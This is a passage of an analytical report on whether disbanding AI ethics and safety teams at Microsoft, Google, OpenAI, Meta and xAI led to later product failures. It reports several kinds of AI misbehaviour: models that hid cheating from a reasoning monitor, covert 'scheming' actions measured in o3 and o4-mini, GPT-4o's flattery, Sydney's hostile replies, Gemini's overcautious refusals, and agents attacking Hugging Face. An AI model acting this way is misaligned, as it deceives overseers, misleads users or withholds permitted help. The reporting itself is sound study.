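In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents had also beaten the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven safety faults for which the researchers had proposed fixes. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results are evidence that part of a safety researcher's work is becoming easier to replace. But the agents worked on faults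 that existing tests could measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, so the results are weaker evidence about what Superalignment did best in 2023, which was finding a way to test a problem that had no test.

### Model cards, datasheets and internal audits

Some well-known papers on AI ethics needed no private data and had authors inside and outside the large companies. Most are connected to Google's Ethical AI group, which Google never closed, so they are only indirect evidence about disbanded teams. But they often appear on lists of what such teams achieved.

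A model card is a short document that describes what an AI model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in October 2018. A datasheet describes the data used to train a model, including where the data came from and who might be missing from it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, at Microsoft and several universities, proposed datasheets in March 2018.

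At least three other groups published similar proposals the same year. IBM researchers suggested "FactSheets" for AI services, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington proposed "data statements" for collections of text, and another group designed a "nutrition label" for datasets. Developers would most likely have ended up with a standard document of this kind even if neither Google nor Microsoft had employed any ethics researchers. Companies and open-source developers now routinely publish model cards, although many leave out details that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

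In January 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the non-profit Partnership on AI, published a framework for internal audits with colleagues at Google. It has five stages, from deciding what to examine to reviewing the results before launch, and draws on audits in industries such as aviation and medicine. An outsider could have written much of it without seeing private documents. But only people with internal access can carry out such an audit, so the published framework cannot replace staff who have permission to use it.

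Working for a company was a hindrance in the case of "Stochastic Parrots", published in March 2021. Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major wrote it with Gebru and Mitchell. They argued that ever-larger language models used too much energy, absorbed prejudices from the internet, and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for understanding. The paper relied on published research, and academics had already studied some of the same problems, including the energy used in training.

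Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, and the dispute led to her departure. The two university authors could publish without Google's approval. Twitter's researchers also needed approval for their study of political amplification, from the company's policy, investor relations, legal and communications staff, none of whom asked for changes. Outside researchers lack companies' private data, but they don't need a company's approval to publish their conclusions.

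The paper became one of the most widely cited in the field, largely because of the dispute. Language models have improved enormously since 2021, and the paper's claim that they produce text without reference to meaning is more contested now, but the questions about training data and energy remain.

### A major fault found from outside

*Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gebru, shows how much researchers can find without internal access. They tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by gender and skin tone.

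| System | Errors on darker-skinned women | Errors on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Gebru was by then working at Microsoft Research, but the study used only services that any customer could buy. The companies released new versions, and a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018 and can't be used to judge current systems.

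This is strong evidence for the sceptics. Two researchers with a good set of photographs found a fault that three companies had either missed or left alone, and all three acted on it. However, the method works only when outsiders can put something into a product and check the answer, as they could with a photograph of a face or with two faces in a Twitter post. Outsiders cannot test a product this way before its release, so customers had been using these systems before anyone measured the fault.

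Outsiders also depend on companies keeping their products open to tests. Duskin and colleagues lost two of their 20 accounts to Twitter's restrictions, and a stricter company could have stopped the whole study.

### The answers side by side

In the table below, "outsiders" includes rival companies. Only the first four rows are about research that a disbanded team did or took over.

| Work | Who did it | Did it need internal access? | Did outsiders have the same result at about the same time? | Who took it up? |
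|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues, politics on Twitter | Twitter's Cortex Applied Research; META took on the follow-up | Yes | No; smaller studies came later | Academics; no announced change to the ranking |
| Yee and colleagues, image cropping | Two authors from META, one from another Twitter team | It helped greatly | Users noticed the fault first but could not measure it well | Twitter, which dropped the crop for ordinary photographs in its phone apps |
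| Gao and colleagues, sparse autoencoders | OpenAI's Superalignment team | For GPT-4, but not for the method | Yes; Anthropic published two weeks earlier | Other interpretability researchers |
| Burns and colleagues, weak-to-strong generalization | OpenAI's Superalignment team | For GPT-4, but not for smaller models | No exact match; a related study came a month later | Academics, and later Anthropic |
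| Model cards | Mostly Google | No | Yes, in similar forms | Most large AI developers |
| Datasheets for datasets | Microsoft and universities | No | Yes, in similar forms | Many dataset makers |
| Internal audit framework | Google and the Partnership on AI | To use it, but not to write it | Unclear | Researchers; use inside companies is hard to trace |
| "Stochastic Parrots" | University of Washington and Google | No | Earlier papers covered parts of it | Researchers and the wider public |
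| *Gender Shades* | MIT and Microsoft Research | No | Does not apply; it was outside work | The three companies tested |

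## What moved to other teams and what did not

The sceptics' third premise is that other staff at the same company took over the disbanded teams' duties. Companies usually support this by pointing to the people who kept their jobs. But when a company breaks up a team, the people may go to one department and their review duties to another, while the tools they built stay on a website for anyone to use. The team's authority to object to a launch and its view across all the company's products are harder to trace. Someone who sees every product can notice that five product teams are about to make the same mistake, which staff who each work on one product may miss.

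### Microsoft's card game and the people who ran it

Judgment Call, the role-playing game that Microsoft's Ethics and Society team created, survived the closure almost intact because the team had already posted it online, where designers could go on using it. Each player draws cards naming a person the product might affect, one of Microsoft's AI principles, and a rating from one to five stars. The player then writes an imaginary review of the product from that person's point of view. For example, a blind customer might give a shopping app one star for inclusiveness. The group reads the reviews and discusses what to change.

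The game helps designers think of harms, but they can't learn from it what Microsoft's principles require of a particular product. The team explained that in person. "Our job was to show them," a former employee told Platformer. Without the team, a designer who had the cards would not know what the team had decided about a similar product two years earlier, unless someone had recorded or still remembered the decision.

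The ethics team members whom Microsoft transferred to other teams in October 2022 remembered its work and could have given their new colleagues the same advice, although Platformer does not report how many still did ethics work. The seven or so who remained on the team said they were too few to carry out its ambitious plans. They had begun to study the risks of using OpenAI's technology throughout Microsoft's products when the company laid them off in March 2023.

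That last project is the clearest gap. It covered every product, so John Montgomery's plan to move the work into individual product teams had no obvious place for it. One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products. The employee had an interest in saying so, but the project's description supports the claim.

The Office of Responsible AI, which stayed open, could have taken the project on, and Microsoft's staff numbers suggest that the company had people with time for it. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, just over a third of them full time. A year later, Microsoft's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* put the total at more than 400 at the end of 2023, over half of them full time. On these figures, full-time staff rose from about 120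 to at least 200 in the months after the closure.

This headcount is better evidence that the work continued than anything Microsoft said when it closed the team. But it covers the whole company, with no separate figure for the Office of Responsible AI, and it is nearly three years old. It presumably includes engineers who build safety filters and lawyers who follow new regulations. Their work is useful, but it is different from helping a designer work out what fairness means for her product.

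The closure removed little formal authority, because the team had never been able to block a launch. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI ran the Sensitive Uses reviews, which could restrict a product.

### Google's reviewers

Google began to move its ethics reviews before it split the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. In its progress report for 2023, Google wrote that it was integrating AI reviews into enterprise risk management, its general system for tracking risks to the business. Some product divisions had also developed their own reviews. Other people had therefore begun to do part of the team's job before the split, which supports Google's side of the argument.

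The new process compared early product designs with existing law, expected legislation, technical standards and Google's own AI principles. This may have given reviewers more influence, since the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found that product teams listened most when the law required a change. But if no law or standard covered a harm, reviewers would have to identify it by applying the principles, which were the old team's speciality.

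Most of the team moved to trust and safety. In April 2024 Pichai told employees that Google was investing more in AI testing there and that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". BNN Bloomberg (2024) interpreted the announcement as an attempt to make one central team accountable for the risks of consumer products. Google's reviewers moved from a small central team to a larger one, so they had a better chance than Microsoft's transferred staff of keeping an overview of many products.

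Google's later *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a more formal system in which a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. Products built with those models go through central expert reviews and separate forums for particular kinds of application. A council on artificial general intelligence sits above these reviews and forums. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

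Some of Google's ethics staff had much less formal power in 2022. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the Responsible AI research division, said no other part of the company had to ask his division for an ethics review. His colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product, and if they failed, the product went ahead without them. He thought YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions, because those teams heard from customers when something went wrong. Product teams could usually avoid Responsible Innovation, a separate team, as well.

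If Google now reviews every launch as systematically as it claims, product teams have less freedom to avoid scrutiny than before the split. However, the names of the forums do not show how often those forums refuse a launch.

### From DeepMind to global affairs

In 2024, Pichai moved Google's responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to be near the people who built the models. In September 2026, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs. The company said bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

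Both reasons are sensible, but they favor different arrangements. Safety staff hear about a new model early when they work beside developers, but they can compare problems more easily when they work beside each other. Google has not explained publicly why it gave more weight to the second advantage in 2026.

Blueprint for Free Speech, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the team's members feared having less access to the work of the people developing Gemini, Google's main AI model. Without that access, they might not know which questions to study. They also worried about their independence and their ability to detect threats, which DIGITIMES says included cybersecurity threats in new models. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

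Their requests suggest that the concern was sincere, although a researcher might also prefer DeepMind for her career. They made these predictions before the move, and a month is too short to tell whether they were right.

In global affairs, the team is more independent of DeepMind because it no longer answers to people who want to release DeepMind's models. But global affairs has to persuade legislators and the public that Google's products are safe. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the team's new managers might care a great deal about how and when to publish the result.

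The effect will depend partly on whether the team is still represented where DeepMind makes decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council that reviews DeepMind's research and projects. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. According to the job titles in Richardson and King (2026), *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, King was still at DeepMind in February 2026, and Laurie Richardson ran trust and safety as a separate department. If King or one of her former colleagues remains on the council, the team can still take a worrying test result to people who can act on it.

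A promise about staff numbers would be less reassuring, judging by one Google made in 2021. That May, Marian Croak announced that the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later Alex Hanna, who had recently left, told Tech Brew that this "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said that the teams were growing, but Google declined to give figures. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left at the same time as Hanna, thought the numbers mattered less than people supposed. However much money Google gave the team, he said, "it's not changing the power dynamics at all".

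### What became of OpenAI's safety researchers

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, the members who stayed joined its general research division. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, went to Anthropic, and his successor, John Schulman, followed him there that August.

OpenAI continued to research Superalignment's question of how a weaker supervisor can oversee a more capable system after the team was disbanded. In March 2025 it published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Two of its authors, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had also worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In the new study, a weaker model read a stronger model's written reasoning and detected cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat.

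Two weeks after the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI also announced a new Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. The technology publication The Information pointed out in 2024 that the committee's members, Sam Altman and three other directors, made up half of the eight-person board. That September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a model's release. Superalignment never had that power, so OpenAI did not remove a veto by closing the team.

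Mission Alignment, which promoted OpenAI's purpose inside and outside the company, had fewer traceable duties. When it closed in February 2026, its head, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. He had left the company by August, so OpenAI retained his knowledge for only a few months after the team closed.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, a new position. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His work had included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

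### The dispute over Preparedness

The reported closure of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, came a few weeks after the merger. The Financial Times reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyber-attacks. According to Dent, OpenAI called this part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its public share sale. Dent refers to staff cuts, but Constantin reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. He stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (roughly, "OpenAI dissolves the team that deals with rebel AIs").

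An OpenAI spokesperson gave the same denial to Constantin and to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her article, and said she should have. When she updated the article on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

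The two sides agree that OpenAI divided the duties by subject, but disagree about whether the people who now have those duties still form a team.

OpenAI's position seems reasonable, since many teams have a specialist for each subject and one manager over all of them, and Jain can see the results for every kind of risk. But Jain is also responsible for the company's other safety work, and Scandinaro, whose only job had been Preparedness, now works on one of its subjects. If nobody else leads the group full time, OpenAI has kept the duties but lost the unit that combined them, which would count as a disbanding by the definition used here. A list of the team's current members and leader would probably settle whether that happened.

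The answer matters because dangers can combine, so someone has to read the specialists' results together. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is fairly good at breaking into computers, and another finds that it can work for a long time without supervision. Each might consider their own result acceptable, but a model with both abilities could attack a company while nobody was watching. OpenAI's agents had shown both abilities in July, when they attacked the software company Hugging Face.

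That person could work outside the Preparedness team. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework assigned the review of such assessments to a Safety Advisory Group, senior safety staff who advise the company's leaders. If the group still meets and its members have time to study the results, part of the combined view has survived, whether the Financial Times or OpenAI is right. But the advisers need thorough tests to review, and they will probably get them only if someone below them plans the tests as a set.

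### The case for integration

Some safety specialists thought OpenAI had been right to break up Superalignment. Several told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who see the safety team as outsiders who slow them down have less reason to tell it about a problem early. The safety team, in turn, may work on questions that have little to do with the models its colleagues are building.

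Google's experience gives some support for a different kind of integration, bringing scattered people together under one manager. In 2021 it combined five or six responsible AI teams into one division. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, told Tech Brew that this had made it easier to set common goals and work with other teams. She described one result, software that would produce model cards more automatically. Such a tool is useful only if many product teams adopt it, and a large division with senior support can arrange that more easily than several small teams can.

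OpenAI's later research partly tests the specialists' argument. In September 2025 the company published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming here means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. The researchers trained two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then ran 26 tests for "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding information from a user.

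| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. After the training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for some of the change.

OpenAI was therefore still doing research close to Superalignment's subject 16 months after it dissolved the team, and on models that it sold to customers. This is strong evidence that safety research at the company did not stop. It is weaker evidence for integration, because a separate team could have done the same study, just as Superalignment had been able to retrain GPT-4 for its own experiments. Apollo Research did part of the work, so the substitute for the old team was partly outside the company.

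It is also impossible to tell from published papers how much research was never done. If the researchers who moved to other teams were as short of computing power as Superalignment reportedly was, OpenAI could publish a good safety paper every few months and still do less safety research than a team with enough computing power would have done.

The strongest reason to keep safety separate from research has more to do with disagreements than with the research itself. When the two have different heads, a dispute between them has to go to someone more senior, so at least three people know about it. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in July 2026, Glaese can settle such a dispute herself. She may do it well, and faster than a committee would. But if she is under pressure to finish a model, the executives above her may never learn that anyone objected. The board's committee can delay a release,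 but only if someone tells it about the problem.

Researchers who need the cooperation of people who build models probably work better inside those people's teams, but a separate group is probably better for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A company could do both by placing researchers in ordinary teams and keeping a small independent group to judge the results. OpenAI's arrangement may resemble this if the board's committee has its own source of information about new models.

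### The cost of moving people repeatedly

Even a sensible reorganisation disrupts the work, and some of these companies have reorganised often. Ali, Christin and colleagues found in their interviews that frequent team changes made it hard for ethics staff to find the knowledge they needed and maintain the relationships their work depended on. An ethics worker might spend months getting to know a product manager well enough to hear about a launch in advance, then have to start again when one of them moved.

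Suppose each reorganisation leaves 80 per cent of these working relationships intact, and nobody has time to form new ones in between. After four reorganisations, about 41 per cent would be left (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), though no single reorganisation would look especially harmful. In practice people do form new relationships, so the damage depends on how much time passes between reorganisations.

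That time has been short at OpenAI. Stan counts the July 2026 merger as the second in less than two years to put safety under a research leader. Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng, and Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months. ETV Bharat reports that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Google has left more time between changes, but anyone who moved from its research division to DeepMind in 2024 and on to global affairs in 2026 has worked in three parts of the company in about two and a half years.

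Such moves do more harm to advisers than to people with formal authority. A product team that needs a reviewer's approval to launch has to find the new reviewer after a reorganisation. Advisers without that power have to approach the product team themselves, and the team may have little reason to reply.

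## Failures after the teams were gone, and whether closure caused them

Critics of the closures look at what went wrong afterward, because harm should increase once a team that was preventing it is gone. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have all released AI products that failed publicly, some within weeks of a closure. But these companies were also releasing far more AI products than before, and would probably have had more failures even if they had kept every team.

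Five questions help to separate a consequence from a coincidence:

1. Did the closure come first?
2. Was the failure within the team's remit?
3. Had the team warned of it?
4. Did anyone else at the company hold the duty?
5. Did companies that kept such teams avoid the failure?

A closure cannot have caused a failure that came before it, and probably did not cause one outside the team's remit. Cases where a team warned of a danger and the company went ahead anyway are harder to interpret, because the team foresaw the problem but keeping it might have changed nothing. Companies that kept their teams are the closest thing to a control group, though they differ in many other ways.

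### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI language model, to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, some testers had published long conversations in which it insulted them or declared its love for them, sometimes under the name Sydney. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom* mentioned Sydney and mistakes in Microsoft's first demonstrations alongside the news that the company had closed its Ethics and Society team.

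Microsoft closed the team a month after the launch, so the closure cannot be the cause. The cut to about seven people in October 2022 could be the cause, but it may have come too late to affect the basic design. People outside the company were already using a version of the chatbot that November, when a complaint about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney appeared on Microsoft's support forum.

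The team's remit included the chatbot, but the team's known memo from that period was about Bing Image Creator. The known warning about the chatbot came from OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told Microsoft it would take time to reduce the chatbot's strange and inaccurate replies.

Microsoft explained a week after the launch that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company soon limited conversations to five questions. A designer who had imagined a lonely or hostile user before the launch might have tried a long conversation and proposed the same limit. The Office of Responsible AI could have done so too. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it had increased that office's "scale and scope", but the office did not prevent the problem.

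Google still had its Responsible Innovation team when it first demonstrated Bard, and that demonstration also contained an error. Bard never became as notorious as Sydney, but Google opened it to the public in March, after seeing Microsoft's trouble.

Haste may explain Bing Chat's failures better than missing staff does. John Montgomery had given haste as the reason for the October cut, and a company in a hurry is likely both to shrink a team that slows launches and to launch too soon. The cut and the early launch would then occur together even if the team had no effect. Gizmodo itself doubted that executives had been listening to the team before they closed it.

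### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, users found that Google's chatbot Gemini made historically inaccurate pictures, such as Second World War German soldiers of many races. It also refused some ordinary requests. Google stopped it from making pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended.

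Google had split its Responsible Innovation team only weeks earlier, so most of the work on the feature must have come before the split. By the end of 2023, when the team was still whole, Google had agreed to offer photorealistic pictures of people. The reviewers therefore probably had a chance to comment on the plan, though Google has not published what they said. But people who were changing departments that month may have had to do the last checks.

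The fault also arose because Gemini's designers overcorrected for bias towards lighter skin, a concern Google had taken seriously since Imagen. Musk and others took this as proof that Google cared too much about such matters. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI group, argued in Time that Google had failed to think through the foreseeable ways people would use the system, and that ethics work was not to blame.

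Mitchell's view fits Raghavan's explanation better. Someone had evidently thought about requests for a picture of a doctor, but nobody with enough influence had considered a medieval king. However, a company can make that kind of mistake even with an ethics team, and her argument does not depend on the January split.

Axios reported in March 2024 that Meta's image generator made similar historical mistakes. The more likely explanation is that both companies had tried to correct the same bias in the same crude way, but a critic could count Meta's mistakes as a second case against closures because the company had broken up its Responsible AI team four months earlier.

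### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the update came to be released. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

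A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the user score has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody has asked it to.

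Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the test results and the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought its biggest mistake was trusting those results over the expert testers' judgment.

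OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team eleven months earlier, but ChatGPT's ordinary safety was largely outside the team's remit. The strongest link is that flattery is an everyday version of a problem close to the team's subject, which is that a model trained to win people's approval may learn to please them instead of telling them the truth. Someone from the team might have been able to identify the problem that the testers only sensed.

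But OpenAI still employed people who understood the danger. It had discussed flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related subjects such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over such behaviour even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement, which would give its testers more authority than Superalignment ever had.

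Rivals had the same fault in a milder form. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that five leading chatbots, including the company's own, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* quotes a rule that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed such passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were errors that contradicted the company's policies, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

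Meta closed Responsible Innovation in 2022, broke up Responsible AI in November 2023, and released the chatbots early in 2024. Either team could have advised on them. The subject had already drawn attention by then. US senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023, while Responsible AI still existed. After the Reuters story, Markey blamed the company's attitude, saying that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety".

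Other staff had seen the danger in time. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to romantic chatbots that posed as minors for adult users. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Two months later an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that generative AI managers had refused, saying the decision was Zuckerberg's.

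Meta accuses the attorney general of cherry-picking. Stone points out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. Sinha and Davis therefore seem to have won the argument they cared about most. But according to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed".

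Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, also approved the document on what chatbots could say. This makes it hard to argue that Meta had nobody left to notice the problems. A separate team with time to read 200 pages might still have caught drafting errors and struck out the worst examples, which Meta itself did not defend. Such a team is less likely to have changed the decision on parental controls, if Zuckerberg did reject them himself.

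Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 until it could produce a new version. The start-up Character.AI has also been sued over its companions' conversations with minors, so the danger comes at least partly from this kind of product and not only from Meta's reorganisations.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people so that they appeared to be wearing very little. The non-profit AI Forensics examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the week to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Most of those people were women (Gold, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images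 in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*).

The Independent's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* links the episode to Musk's takeover of Twitter, because the 2022 cuts had left fewer moderators to deal with the images. Those cuts also eliminated Twitter's META team. But META audited Twitter's algorithms, and Grok's image editing reached X three years after the layoffs, so the team's absence was at most a very remote cause.

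More recent cuts matter more. In November 2025 The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Three senior staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving but gave no reasons.

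Even so, X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. The staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted and, Siddiqui and colleagues report, struggled to find out which xAI team to contact.

Meanwhile xAI had deliberately loosened the product. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but dropped that rule by the summer of 2025. Gold reports that Musk complained to staff about the restrictions on Grok's image generator shortly before the scandal. Two state attorneys general later sued several of his companies, and AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) gives their central claim in its headline. A former engineer also claims that xAI dismissed him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges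 he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). If these allegations are true, a larger team of advisers would probably have made little difference.

Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes the problem when "adversarial hacking" gets around Grok's limits. In mid-January xAI announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). But explicit fakes of famous women were still on the Grok platform that June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

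Any company may find some of this difficult to prevent. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the Stanford lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn says users find creative ways around safeguards even when a platform acts in good faith. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold suitable safeguards exist but make a product slower and more expensive to run, and sometimes block harmless requests. However, many of Grok's users asked for the images openly in public posts, which required little creativity.

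The comparison with rivals supports the critics more strongly here than in any other case. The largest AI companies had bigger safety teams and stricter limits on images of real people. Researchers also found AI videos of apparent minors in sexualised clothing on OpenAI's Sora app, but the scale of the problem on Grok was exceptional. Musk's views could explain both the small safety team and the loose limits, just as haste could explain both parts of the Microsoft case. David Evan Harris, who left his job in responsible AI at Meta in 2023, offered an industry-wide explanation when he told Siddiqui and colleagues that companies were lowering their guardrails to show user growth.

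### Hate speech on Twitter

Researchers have better measurements for Twitter than for the other companies because they could count the same kind of post before and after the layoffs. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2025) covers English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022.

The researchers collected posts containing slurs and other hateful terms during five random five-minute periods each day. They then used software to discard posts that were unlikely to be toxic or were mainly sexual. They read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 clearly harmful. For a baseline, they collected posts containing common words such as "thing", then scaled up both samples to estimate weekly totals.

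| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +50% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on baseline posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% (the study says 24%) |

Posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled. The worst week came in April 2023, during a boycott of a beer brand that had advertised with a transgender woman. Hateful posts still rose by 44 per cent when that week is excluded.

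The result closest to META's work is the number of likes per post, which would tend to rise if Twitter's ranking showed hateful posts to more people. It rose by 13 per cent for hateful posts and 7 per cent for baseline posts. Most of the extra likes on hateful posts therefore came from an increase in the number of those posts, which was mainly a matter for moderators, not a team that audited algorithms.

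Hickey and colleagues say they cannot establish what caused the rise. It began just before the purchase, perhaps because users expected Musk to relax the rules. Most of the staff then left, including many in trust and safety. Twitter dissolved an outside council that advised on moderation, restored accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, and in April 2023 deleted protections for transgender people from its policy. The United States also held midterm elections two weeks after the purchase.

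A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. Isolating the effect of losing META would require a second Twitter where Musk made every other change but kept that team. The study is good evidence that hate speech rose and stayed high for months, but it provides almost no evidence about the ethics team's value.

### Who gave the warnings

| Failure | Did the closure come first? | Was it in the team's remit? | Who is known to have seen a problem? | Did companies with such teams avoid it? |
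|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | The cut did, but the closure did not | Yes | OpenAI | Bard was milder, but came later |
| Gemini's pictures | Yes, by weeks | Yes | Nobody | No clear comparison |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Loosely | Some expert testers | Only partly |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes | Yes | Child safety staff | No clear comparison |
| Grok's images | Yes, by three years | No | X's safety staff | Mostly |

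No disbanded team is known to have warned of the failure that followed its closure. This is weak evidence against the teams, because most were disbanded before the product existed. More importantly, in four of the five cases someone else saw a problem before release, and the company went ahead anyway.

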